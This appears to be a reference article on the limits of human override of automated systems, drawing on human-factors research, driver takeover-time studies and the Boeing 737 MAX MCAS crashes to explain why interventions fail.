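# Limits on human override of automated control

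## What does it mean to override an automated system?

Overriding an automated system means stopping, vetoing, replacing or overpowering something it is doing or is about to do. Suppose a car with automatic parking assistance is backing into a space while its driver stands on the pavement. She sees a group of preschoolers approaching, halts the manoeuvre, waits until they have passed and lets the car finish. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives this imagined case as an example of the simplest kind of human intervention. The intervention works because the driver is watching and can reach a control that acts at once.

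Designers of aircraft, power stations, trains and cars often count on a person to override the automated system when it goes wrong. This safeguard can fail if the person lets a harmful action go ahead or interferes with a machine that was doing the right thing.

### Automation, supervision and the loop

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. When a machine does the moment-to-moment work, the person becomes its supervisor, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning the operation, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. An override is a form of intervention, and its quality depends heavily on the monitoring and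 diagnosis that come before it.

People who work on automation also describe a human as "in" or "out of" the loop. The loop is probably the control loop of engineering, in which a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it and senses the result. The phrase goes back at least to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, but its meaning remained imprecise. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019) tried to define it for cars in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, and found that specialists in their own working group disagreed about what the loop was. In their definition, a driver is in the loop when she physically controls the car and monitors the driving situation. She is on the loop when a machine controls the car and she still monitors. She is out of the loop when she is not monitoring, whether or not she is steering. To monitor, she must understand how the situation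 will develop as well as watch the road. The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. For example, a driver stays partly in the loop when a system steers but she can feel its forces through the wheel.

To cover plants and aircraft as well as cars, it is more useful to say that an operator is out of the loop when she has lost track of the process, or lost the skill to run it, because a machine has been running it. This definition excludes a driver who daydreams in an ordinary car, whom Merat and colleagues count as out of the loop. It also covers a pilot who watches every gauge attentively but can no longer fly the approach by hand.

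Being on the loop, or supervising an automated system as it runs, is awkward. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) uses a coffee maker to show why. Someone who sets the timer and goes to bed is out of the loop, with no downside. Someone who has to supervise the machine overnight must know the sequence of states it goes through, have a display of the current one, and be ready to step in if a transition fails, so they won't get much sleep.

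### Forms of override

A veto comes before the machine acts. In another of Herrmann's examples, an AI component in a warehouse system decides to reorder a product, and an employee can adjust the order before it goes out. A stop interrupts an action already under way, as in the parking case. In a takeover, the person takes continuous manual control. The same driver might see that the car is about to roll over the unprotected ground around a tree, and park it herself. Overpowering differs from a takeover because the machine keeps acting while the person pushes against it, as when a driver turns the wheel against a motor that is steering the car back into its lane. A person can also switch off a protection so that the machine does not act when the triggering condition occurs. Herrmann's plant operator partly does this by raising the pressure threshold for a pump warning.

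Herrmann uses "intervention" only for temporary changes after which the automation resumes, which excludes emergency stops. "Override" includes emergency stops, because people can mistime one or use one by mistake, as they can with any other control.

These acts require different things of people. With a veto, the effect of inattention depends on the default. An inattentive reviewer delays an action that needs approval, but lets it through if the machine proceeds unless someone objects. A takeover is more demanding than a stop because the person must then run the process. Switching off a protection takes little effort, but the consequences may appear hours later, during someone else's shift.

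### Two ways to be wrong

Whether an override helps depends on whether the machine was right.

| | The person lets the action stand | The person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | Correct acceptance | Wrong override |
| **The machine is wrong** | Missed override | Correct override |

An automated system's action counts as "right" only if it is right for the situation, so obeying an instruction is not enough. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, selected the first navigation beacon on a list presented by their flight management computer. The beacon was at Bogotá, far behind them. The computer began turning the aircraft towards it, and shortly afterwards the aircraft hit a mountain. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) opens with this accident. The computer followed its instruction,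 but the turn was still a wrong action in the table's sense.

The same report describes an experiment that comes close to measuring both errors. Participants looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Before answering, they saw the verdict of an automated detector, which was accurate 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time depending on the group. The participants' error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. (Both figures come from signal detection analysis, so they are not simple percentages of mistaken answers.) At every level of reliability, participants erred more often by agreeing with the detector than by disagreeing with it.

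The 0.27 probably overstates how often people deferred, though. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who errs when the detector errs has given the same answer, including a participant who ignored the detector and failed to see the soldier. How often people defer also depends on the set-up. In companion studies, participants recorded their own judgements first and later chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or the detector's. Among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81 per cent still chose their own answers.

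### Misuse and disuse

The standard vocabulary for these failures comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished four relations between people and automation. Use is operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse is designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves operators with whatever tasks remain.

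Misuse differs from missed overrides, and disuse from wrong overrides, in several ways, though recent work on AI advice comes close to equating them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) matches misuse to overreliance and disuse to underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which are the two error cells of the table.

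The most important mismatch is that misuse and disuse describe how someone relies on a machine, given what they could reasonably have known, whereas missed and wrong overrides are outcomes of single cases. Dzindolet and colleagues treat misuse as relying on an aid when a rational person would do better to ignore it. Suppose a detector is right 90 per cent of the time, and a person working alone is right 70 per cent of the time and cannot tell which of the detector's verdicts are wrong. Her best policy is to accept them all. She will then miss an override every time the detector errs, but she has not misused it. Similarly, someone who sensibly distrusts a poor machine will sometimes override it when it happens to be right, and this is not disuse.

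Disuse also covers behaviour that involves no override. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers altogether, and a controller that nobody switches on takes no action that anyone could override. Abuse has no cell in the table, although it can make both errors more common. Lee and See add that reliance is often a matter of degree. A pilot may leave one mode of an autopilot engaged and fly the rest by hand, so a whole flight rarely fits into one cell.

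### The chain behind a correct override

An override prevents harm only if the person notices that something is wrong, diagnoses it, decides to intervene and acts, and the action takes effect in time. The amount of diagnosis needed varies. A person stopping a parking car needs only to see that children are near, but taking over a chemical process requires some idea of what the process is doing.

If each link has some probability of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of a correct override when one is needed is their product:

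P(correct override) = P(notice) × P(diagnose) × P(decide) × P(act) × P(effect in time)

A product of probabilities can never be larger than its smallest factor. If four links in a chain each hold with probability 0.99 and a fifth holds with probability 0.2, the whole chain holds about 19 per cent of the time. Making the four strong links perfect would raise that only to 20 per cent. A chain of five links at 0.95 has no obviously weak link, but it holds only 77 per cent of the time.

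The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had a working helm and plenty of time to override the automated navigation system, but did not realise that they needed to. The system malfunctioned and, as Lee and See recount, the ship drifted off course for a full day before it ran aground. Barshi points to a similar failure in the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, which he thinks likely happened in part because the pilots did not recognise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in "heading mode" instead of changing to "navigation mode".

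Automation can itself weaken the early links. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that an automatic controller may hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. The operator then gets the first cue late and has less time to respond. All the human steps must fit into the time budget, which runs from the first available cue to the last moment an override can still prevent harm. A machine that responds slowly shortens this budget because the operator must act earlier. For failures that develop within a few seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response is adequate. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argued, they should not build the plant.

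### The override-impaired region

These probabilities depend on the circumstances as well as on the machine and the person. An operator who has been controlling a process by hand may catch a fault that the same operator would miss after an hour of uneventful watching. This reference therefore uses "override-impaired region" as a working term, not an established one, for the conditions in which override is unreliable.

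Let s be the state of the system, o the state of the operator and e the environment. Let m(s, o, e) be the probability that the operator lets the machine's action stand when the machine is wrong, and w(s, o, e) the probability that the operator opposes the action when the machine is right. The override-impaired region is the set of conditions (s, o, e) in which m exceeds a stated rate α or w exceeds a stated rate β.

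The two errors have separate limits because their consequences can be very different. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. In that setting, α should be much stricter than β. But this argument depends on a safe fallback, which a pilot in flight often lacks. A pilot can lose the aircraft by overriding a correct recovery manoeuvre or by failing to override a faulty autopilot.

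An average miss rate can hide conditions in which operators miss most of a machine's errors. Suppose 98 per cent of the errors occur in easy conditions, where operators miss 1 per cent of them, and 2 per cent occur in hard conditions, where operators miss 90 per cent. The overall miss rate is 2.8 per cent, which would meet a 5 per cent limit even though operators catch only one in ten errors in the hard conditions.

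### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper gives a reason to expect that automation will push people into such conditions. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical manufacturing, with examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer does not know how to automate. The easy parts of the job disappear, and the operator has to watch the machine and take over when conditions become abnormal.

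Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which decays without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions. After a long spell of monitoring, the same person may make it oscillate around the target, and then cannot easily tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of their own correction. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, and Bainbridge concluded that they then need to be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload.

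Knowledge decays in a similar way. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to understand the plant's current state, which takes time. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must act suddenly has not had that time. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

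Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then someone must notice when the alarms fail. When a computer makes decisions faster and using more information than a person can, the person cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

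Bainbridge's paper is a short review and argument that reports no new experiment, and some of the findings it collects favour automation. In one study, manual control gave better performance on a single control loop, but an autopilot did better in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots facing an emergency with their aircraft reported planning more when the autopilot was flying, perhaps because it freed them to think. The evidence therefore supports the claim that automation removes practice in the skills a takeover requires, unless operators get that practice another way, but not the broader claim that automation makes operators worse. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator, and thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, might need the greatest investment in training.

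Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. This seems to be what Parasuraman and Riley call disuse, and on any given night it may well have been a wrong override. Bainbridge connected it with the operators' need for skill, including knowing that they could take over adequately if they had to. If she was right, running the process manually also gave them practice for when the automation failed.

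## How much time does a person need to take over?

Bainbridge's plant operators had up to half an hour to prepare before taking control, but a driver who must take over from an automated car often has less than 10 seconds. In both settings, an override can work only if

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(system) ≤ T

where T is the time from the first available cue to the moment of harm, and t(system) is the part of T that the machine uses up in responding to the person's command. The first four terms make up the takeover time, which ends with the person's first effective control input. (The stages can overlap. A driver may move her foot towards the brake while she is still working out what is ahead.)

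The time budget, as defined earlier, is T minus t(system). Driving researchers usually use the term for all of T, the time until the collision or the limit of what the automation can handle. A driver with a "7-second budget" in one of their experiments therefore has less than 7 seconds to act.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 210 metres ahead, which it will reach in 7 seconds unless it brakes. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs v²/2a = 900/16, or about 56 metres, to stop, so the driver must start braking within the first 154 metres, or 5.1 seconds. Braking lasts 3.75 seconds but reduces the time available to the driver by only 1.9 seconds, because the car would have covered the same 56 metres in 1.9 seconds at full speed. For an aircraft or a chemical plant, the last state from which recovery is possible is harder to calculate, but the person must still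 act before the system passes it.

### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on conditionally automated driving, in which the driver may do something else until the car signals her to take over. It defines takeover time as the time from that signal to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers generally detect this input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent. The mean takeover times quoted in the review range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds.

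Those figures come from an earlier meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Its 520 data points are averages for groups of drivers under particular conditions, so individual drivers must vary more than the range suggests. The tasks also differed greatly. Participants who averaged 0.87 seconds in one experiment only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, while those who averaged 19.8 seconds had a 60-second countdown.

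Urgency has one of the largest effects on takeover time, which averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their posture. A long takeover time may therefore mean only that the driver was in no hurry.

A statistical model fitted to all 520 averages estimates each influence separately. The baseline is an urgent request with a sound, made to a driver who is looking at a hands-free task and has no other traffic to consider. Each of the other rows changes one condition from the baseline.

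| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 |
| No visual task | 1.95 |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 |
| No sound in the request | 2.66 |
| Device held in the hands | 2.71 |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 |
| Low urgency | 3.43 |

Takeover time depends more on whether the driver is holding something than on whether she is distracted in general. In direct comparisons with having no task, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average, while a hands-free visual task added only 0.29 seconds. Moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than perceiving and interpreting the request to take over. Conversation made little difference in an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues tabulate. Young drivers in light traffic took 2.58 seconds with no other task and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation. Heavy traffic had a greater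 effect, raising the time without a conversation to 3.52 seconds.

The evidence on age is mixed. In Körber's experiment, older drivers took over about as quickly as younger ones, but in another experiment in the same review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds to take over, compared with 3.61 for younger drivers. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age across their studies, even though processing speed declines with age. Older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

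Simulator results may not transfer directly to the road. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with each manufacturer's mean falling between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The overall average is less than half that in the meta-analysis. These drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble, so ordinary owners of automated cars may take longer.

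At the other extreme, *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 drivers needed to take over when nothing urgent was happening. Drivers were slower, and their times varied more, after reading a newspaper than after monitoring the system. Overall, takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some of that time was probably unnecessary, for the reason Zhang and colleagues give, but a designer cannot assume that a driver who takes 25 seconds could have taken over in five.

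### Startle and surprise

A sudden loud noise or jolt can startle a person, and she may involuntarily freeze for a moment or jerk at the controls. She is surprised when she realizes that events do not match what she expected. Surprise can follow a quiet cue as well as a loud one, and it especially lengthens diagnosis, because she has to give up one explanation of the situation before she can find another.

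Driving studies give a rough estimate of how much surprise delays a takeover. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about 1 second longer in their first takeover than in their second, but part of that difference comes from practice, since a driver who has taken over once knows what the alert sounds like and what to do. Drivers responded about half a second sooner when they could anticipate the request, for example from the traffic or the weather. Few studies made this second comparison, and neither comparison isolates the effect of startle.

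Most published averages probably understate the delay in a real first emergency. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. Participants also know that a request is coming. *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, whereas a car owner might go for months without one.

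### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Takeover times have a long right tail. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a minority take much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape, and Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their group averages better than a normal distribution did. For the braking example, assume that individual takeover times are lognormal with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The share of drivers who exceed the 5.1 seconds available is

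P(late) = 1 − Φ[(ln 5.125 − ln 2.5) / 0.5] = 1 − Φ(1.44) ≈ 0.076

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. Between 7 and 8 per cent of drivers would start braking too late to stop, although some might still steer around the obstacle or hit it at a lower speed.

The assumed spread is illustrative, but it makes the mean 1.13 times the median, close to the ratio of 1.12 that Zhang and colleagues found in the 14 studies that reported both.

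The mean takeover time in this example is 2.8 seconds, which is 2.3 seconds less than the driver has. A designer can't tell from the mean alone whether the car gives enough warning, because the share of late drivers also depends on how much takeover times vary. With the same mean, only 0.6 per cent of drivers would be late if the log standard deviation were 0.25, but about 12 per cent would be late if it were 0.7, even though the median time would be lower, at 2.2 seconds.

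Small changes in the situation also greatly increase the share of drivers who take over too late. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, stopping takes 112 metres and the driver has 3.25 seconds to take over. About 30 per cent of drivers would then be too late. If the road is dry but surprise adds 1 second to everyone's takeover time, about 16 per cent would be too late, twice the original share.

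Average takeover times can leave out the drivers who matter most, because someone who never responds has no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their meta-analysis cannot show what time budget is safe. Under the lognormal assumption, reducing the late share to one driver in 100,000 would require giving the driver about 21 seconds, or a warning 23 seconds before the obstacle, but the formula is not reliable that far into the tail. If one driver in 100 is asleep and the alert does not wake her, at least 1 per cent of drivers will be late however early it sounds.

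Stanton told the University of Southampton that designers need to accommodate the full range of response times rather than the mean or median. In practice, they have to choose a percentile and accept that some drivers will take longer. Regulators make a similar choice when they set a fixed reaction delay in a certification rule.

### The first input is not recovered control

The braking example assumes that a driver who reaches the brake in time knows what to do and brakes at full strength. Real drivers may have their hands on the wheel well before they understand the traffic around them. According to Liang and colleagues, the time drivers need to get physically ready to steer or brake varies little between takeover situations, possibly because the movement is largely a reflex. They also cite an experiment in which drivers given 7 seconds had low situation awareness (a poor grasp of what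 was around them and what would happen next).

Drivers take longer to stabilise their gaze and steering than to make their first input. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) tracked drivers' eyes in a simulator while automation handed back control, either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. The eye-tracking and vehicle measurements suggested that drivers took about 15 seconds to resume control. After a mentally demanding task, simulator drivers have taken up to 22 seconds to return to normal lane-keeping. These figures are compatible with an average takeover time of under 3 seconds because they measure a later point in the same process.

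Data from real roads show a similar gap between intervening and regaining a margin of safety. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. They excluded planned manoeuvres such as turns and stops at red lights, leaving 6,206 takeovers. In about two thirds of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, usually by a small fraction of a second.

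In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured safety by time-to-collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of the cases, time-to-collision was lowest in the five seconds after disengagement rather than the five seconds before. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter had not resolved after five seconds.

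Physics accounts for part of this deterioration. If the gap s is 30 metres and the closing speed c is 10 m/s, the time-to-collision is 3 seconds. It will keep falling until the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than c²/s, or 3.3 m/s². Even a driver who fully understands the danger needs time to build up that much braking. The recordings show the road and the car's movements but not the driver's eyes, so they cannot separate the effect of poor understanding from that of the time the brakes need. They do show that a logged takeover is weak evidence that the danger had passed by then.

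### How much time to leave after the first input

Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer for the manoeuvre that follows. In the experiments they tabulate, researchers recommended total time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. Mean takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds, which left a buffer of about 6 seconds.

The same researchers tested the idea at Delft University of Technology in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). They put 57 people in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h. Each participant took control nine times, each time with a crash 7 seconds ahead, and had to change lanes to get past it. The researchers varied the traffic density and the difficulty of a memory task that participants did beforehand.

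All participants avoided the crash, but in denser traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. A harder memory task also reduced the minimum time-to-collision but had no clear effect on braking or steering. Participants performed best and felt safest when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after their first input.

This result does not show that giving slow drivers a longer buffer would make them perform as well as fast ones. Everyone had the same 7 seconds, so the participants with 5 to 6 seconds left were those who had responded within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have been better drivers, or the scene may have been easier to read. An early response also leaves the car further from the crash, which by itself tends to increase the smallest time-to-collision.

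Participants generally wanted more than 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues used participants' answers to derive a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.3 seconds to a longer one. The rule matched participants' stated preferences better than the fixed 7 seconds did, reducing the average error by 13 per cent. This is a modest test because the preferences came from the experiment that produced the rule, and nobody drove with the time it would allow. The car would also have to predict the takeover time, and underestimating it for an unusually slow driver could use up most of the added time.

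Mercedes-Benz gives drivers a fixed 10 seconds to take over, according to the Delft researchers. In the braking example, a 10-second warning would leave the driver 8.1 seconds and reduce the share of drivers who are too late from 7.6 to 0.9 per cent.

### Acting before understanding

People respond faster when they have less time, but not by enough to make up the difference. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues that the Delft review tabulates, drivers with 7 seconds to take over responded after 2.89 seconds on average, and drivers with 5 seconds responded after 2.10. The drivers with the shorter warning therefore had about 0.8 seconds less to understand the situation before their first input, and about 1.2 seconds less to deal with it afterwards.

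A driver who acts before she fully understands the situation may be making a reasonable choice rather than panicking. Suppose one more second of looking would raise her chance of choosing the right manoeuvre from 80 to 95 per cent. If she has plenty of time, she should look. But if the extra second would also cut her chance of acting in time from 95 to 70 per cent, her overall chance of success is 76 per cent if she acts now and about 67 per cent if she waits. Acting now is then the better choice, even though more drivers will choose the wrong manoeuvre as a result.

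Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with short time budgets or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered sharply. They caution that a short takeover time can indicate danger rather than a good takeover. Responding quickly can also lead a driver to override the car wrongly. Some cars start to slow down when they issue a takeover request, and a driver who swerves at once may leave a lane in which the car would have stopped safely.

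Very early requests can also cause problems. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve as the warning gets longer and then to decline slowly, because drivers may treat a request with no visible reason as a false alarm. This curve is a qualitative proposal that still needs measurement, and the best warning time probably differs between drivers and situations. Zhang and colleagues argue that engineers should not necessarily aim for the lowest average takeover time. They recommend preparing drivers to take over and using longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles to give them more time.

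## When does the operator lack the physical means to override?

An override can fail for physical reasons even when the operator has noticed the problem, diagnosed it correctly and made the right decision. For example, a driver may reach the brake pedal in time, but the brakes may not work.

| Limit | Why the person's action fails |
|---|---|
| Force | The control is too heavy to move far enough |
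| Authority | The machine's command moves the system further or faster than the person's |
| Reach | No control acts on the faulty function, or the one that does also disables something the person needs |
| Link | The person's command, or the picture she bases it on, arrives late or not at all |
| Speed | The process finishes before anyone could respond |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can undo the harmful step once the machine has taken it |

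Force, authority and reach all contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

### The tail of the 737 MAX

An airliner raises and lowers its nose mainly with two surfaces at the tail. The stabiliser is a small horizontal wing that an electric motor tilts by turning a long screw. This tilting, called trimming, lets the aircraft hold its attitude without constant effort from the pilot. The elevator is a hinged strip along the stabiliser's rear edge, which the pilot moves by pushing or pulling the control column. Because the stabiliser is much larger, it can push the nose down harder than the elevator can hold it up.

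Boeing 737 pilots can run the stabilizer trim motor with thumb switches, disconnect it with a pair of cutout switches, or turn the stabilizer's jackscrew by hand with a wheel beside their knees.

The MAX also had an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could run the motor. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines affected its handling. Boeing also wanted the MAX to fly so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no new simulator training. MCAS acted only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted, when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). It then tilted the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second. If a pilot countered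 this with the thumb switches, MCAS waited five seconds after the pilot stopped, then began again if the sensor reading was still high.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The next morning the aircraft took off from Jakarta as flight 610, and about 11 minutes later it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

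The crew had several apparent problems. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of an approaching stall, and it shook for most of the flight. Messages showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the first officer took 72 seconds to find it and start reading. The cutout switches are in a different checklist, the one for a runaway stabiliser.

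MCAS first acted when the flaps retracted, about two minutes after take-off. The captain had the flaps extended again, which happened to block MCAS for more than two and a half minutes. The flaps then went back up, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS resumed.

Over the next five and a quarter minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed it back up. The thumb switches were strong enough for this. In one exchange MCAS took off about 1.5 units of trim in six seconds, and the captain restored 1.6 units with eight seconds of trimming. (A unit is roughly one degree of stabiliser movement, and lower settings push the nose further down.)

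The captain then handed control to the first officer, who had spent the previous minutes reading the checklist and answering air traffic control. The trim setting was about 5.4 units when MCAS next activated. The first officer's trim inputs in response were too short to restore it.

| Time (UTC) | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Trim setting recorded | Pull on his column |
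|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 units | – |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s, in two inputs | 3.4 units | 65 lb |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb |

In total, he applied 10 seconds of nose-up trim against 23 seconds of nose-down trim. He pulled harder and harder on the column, but the elevator could no longer counteract the stabiliser. The recordings stopped within 11 seconds of the last activation in the table.

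The cutout switches would have stopped MCAS. Another crew had used them on the same aircraft the evening before, with the same faulty sensor. On that flight, too, the first officer found the column "too heavy to hold back", and a third pilot in the observer's seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain used the switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain did not report the runaway stabiliser or his use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn that the switches had worked.

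### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second crew to crash did use the cutout switches. They were operating flight 302, which left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, while the right one stayed near 15. The captain's control column began to shake, and his airspeed and altitude readings became wrong.

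MCAS acted as soon as the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected. In nine seconds it moved the trim from 4.6 units to 2.1, and the captain was pulling with a force of about 90 pounds. He trimmed up for two seconds. MCAS acted again, and he trimmed up for nine seconds, which brought the setting back only to 2.3 units. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and they had disconnected the trim motor within 40 seconds of the first activation.

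With the motor disconnected, the stabiliser did not move when MCAS sent its next command. But the disconnection also left the stabiliser 2.3 units below where it had been before MCAS acted, and it disabled the pilots' thumb switches, so they had only the column and the hand wheel. The MAX had no switch that would stop MCAS and leave electric trim available to the pilots.

For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms). US certification rules allow 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a prolonged one. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and sank when only one did. The engines stayed near take-off thrust, and the airspeed passed the aircraft's operating limit of 340 knots (630 km/h). About 70 seconds after the cutout, the first officer tried the wheel, and a few seconds later he told the captain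 it was not working.

Air loads probably explain why. To turn the wheel, a pilot must drive the screw against the air's force on the tail, which grows roughly with the square of airspeed. Pulling the column back raises the elevator, which adds to the load on the screw. According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, the investigators' earlier interim report found the wheel "not movable" above 220 knots when the stabiliser was 2.5 degrees or more out of trim. At 340 knots, the load for a given tail setting would be about 2.4 times as great as at 220 knots, based on (340/220)².

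The crew then reconnected the motor and made two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and moved the trim from 2.3 units to 1.0. The aircraft dived and crashed, killing everyone on board.

### What certification assumed

In its safety assessment, Boeing judged that a crew could handle an unwanted MCAS activation. KNKT found that Boeing had based this on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem from the changing flight path and the moving trim wheel, and would respond within three seconds, a figure taken from US Federal Aviation Administration guidance. Boeing also assumed that pilots could hold the aircraft with the column alone for a short time, would then promptly trim away the force, and would carry out the runaway-stabiliser procedure from memory if necessary.

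Boeing had tested an unwanted activation in a simulator, but only up to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, the limit at high speed. It did not test the low-speed limit of 2.5 degrees, or simulate the false sensor reading that would set off the other alerts. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would trim out each one. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and so did not have to do the more rigorous failure analyses that might have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

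The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first acted, so in one sense he did respond within three seconds. But he did not use electric trim until MCAS had been running for about 10 seconds, and at the second activation he took eight seconds. KNKT considered this understandable, because pilots respond to the growing force on the column, and pulling back is the natural way to counter it. The alerts he saw concerned airspeed and altitude, and none identified a runaway stabiliser. His training for the MAX had not repeated the runaway stabiliser procedure.

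The difference between pulling on the column and trimming matters because MCAS keeps moving the stabiliser while the pilot pulls. The stabiliser has moved 0.81 degrees after three seconds and 2.43 degrees, close to its limit, after nine. A reaction time measured to the first pull would therefore meet the three-second assumption even though the stabiliser went on to move three times as far.

### A control that works only early

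The same kind of hand wheel worked for the crew on the evening before the Lion Air crash but not for the Ethiopian crew. Whether it worked depended on the aircraft's speed and trim when the pilots reached for it. The wheel is harder to turn if the crew diagnoses the fault late.

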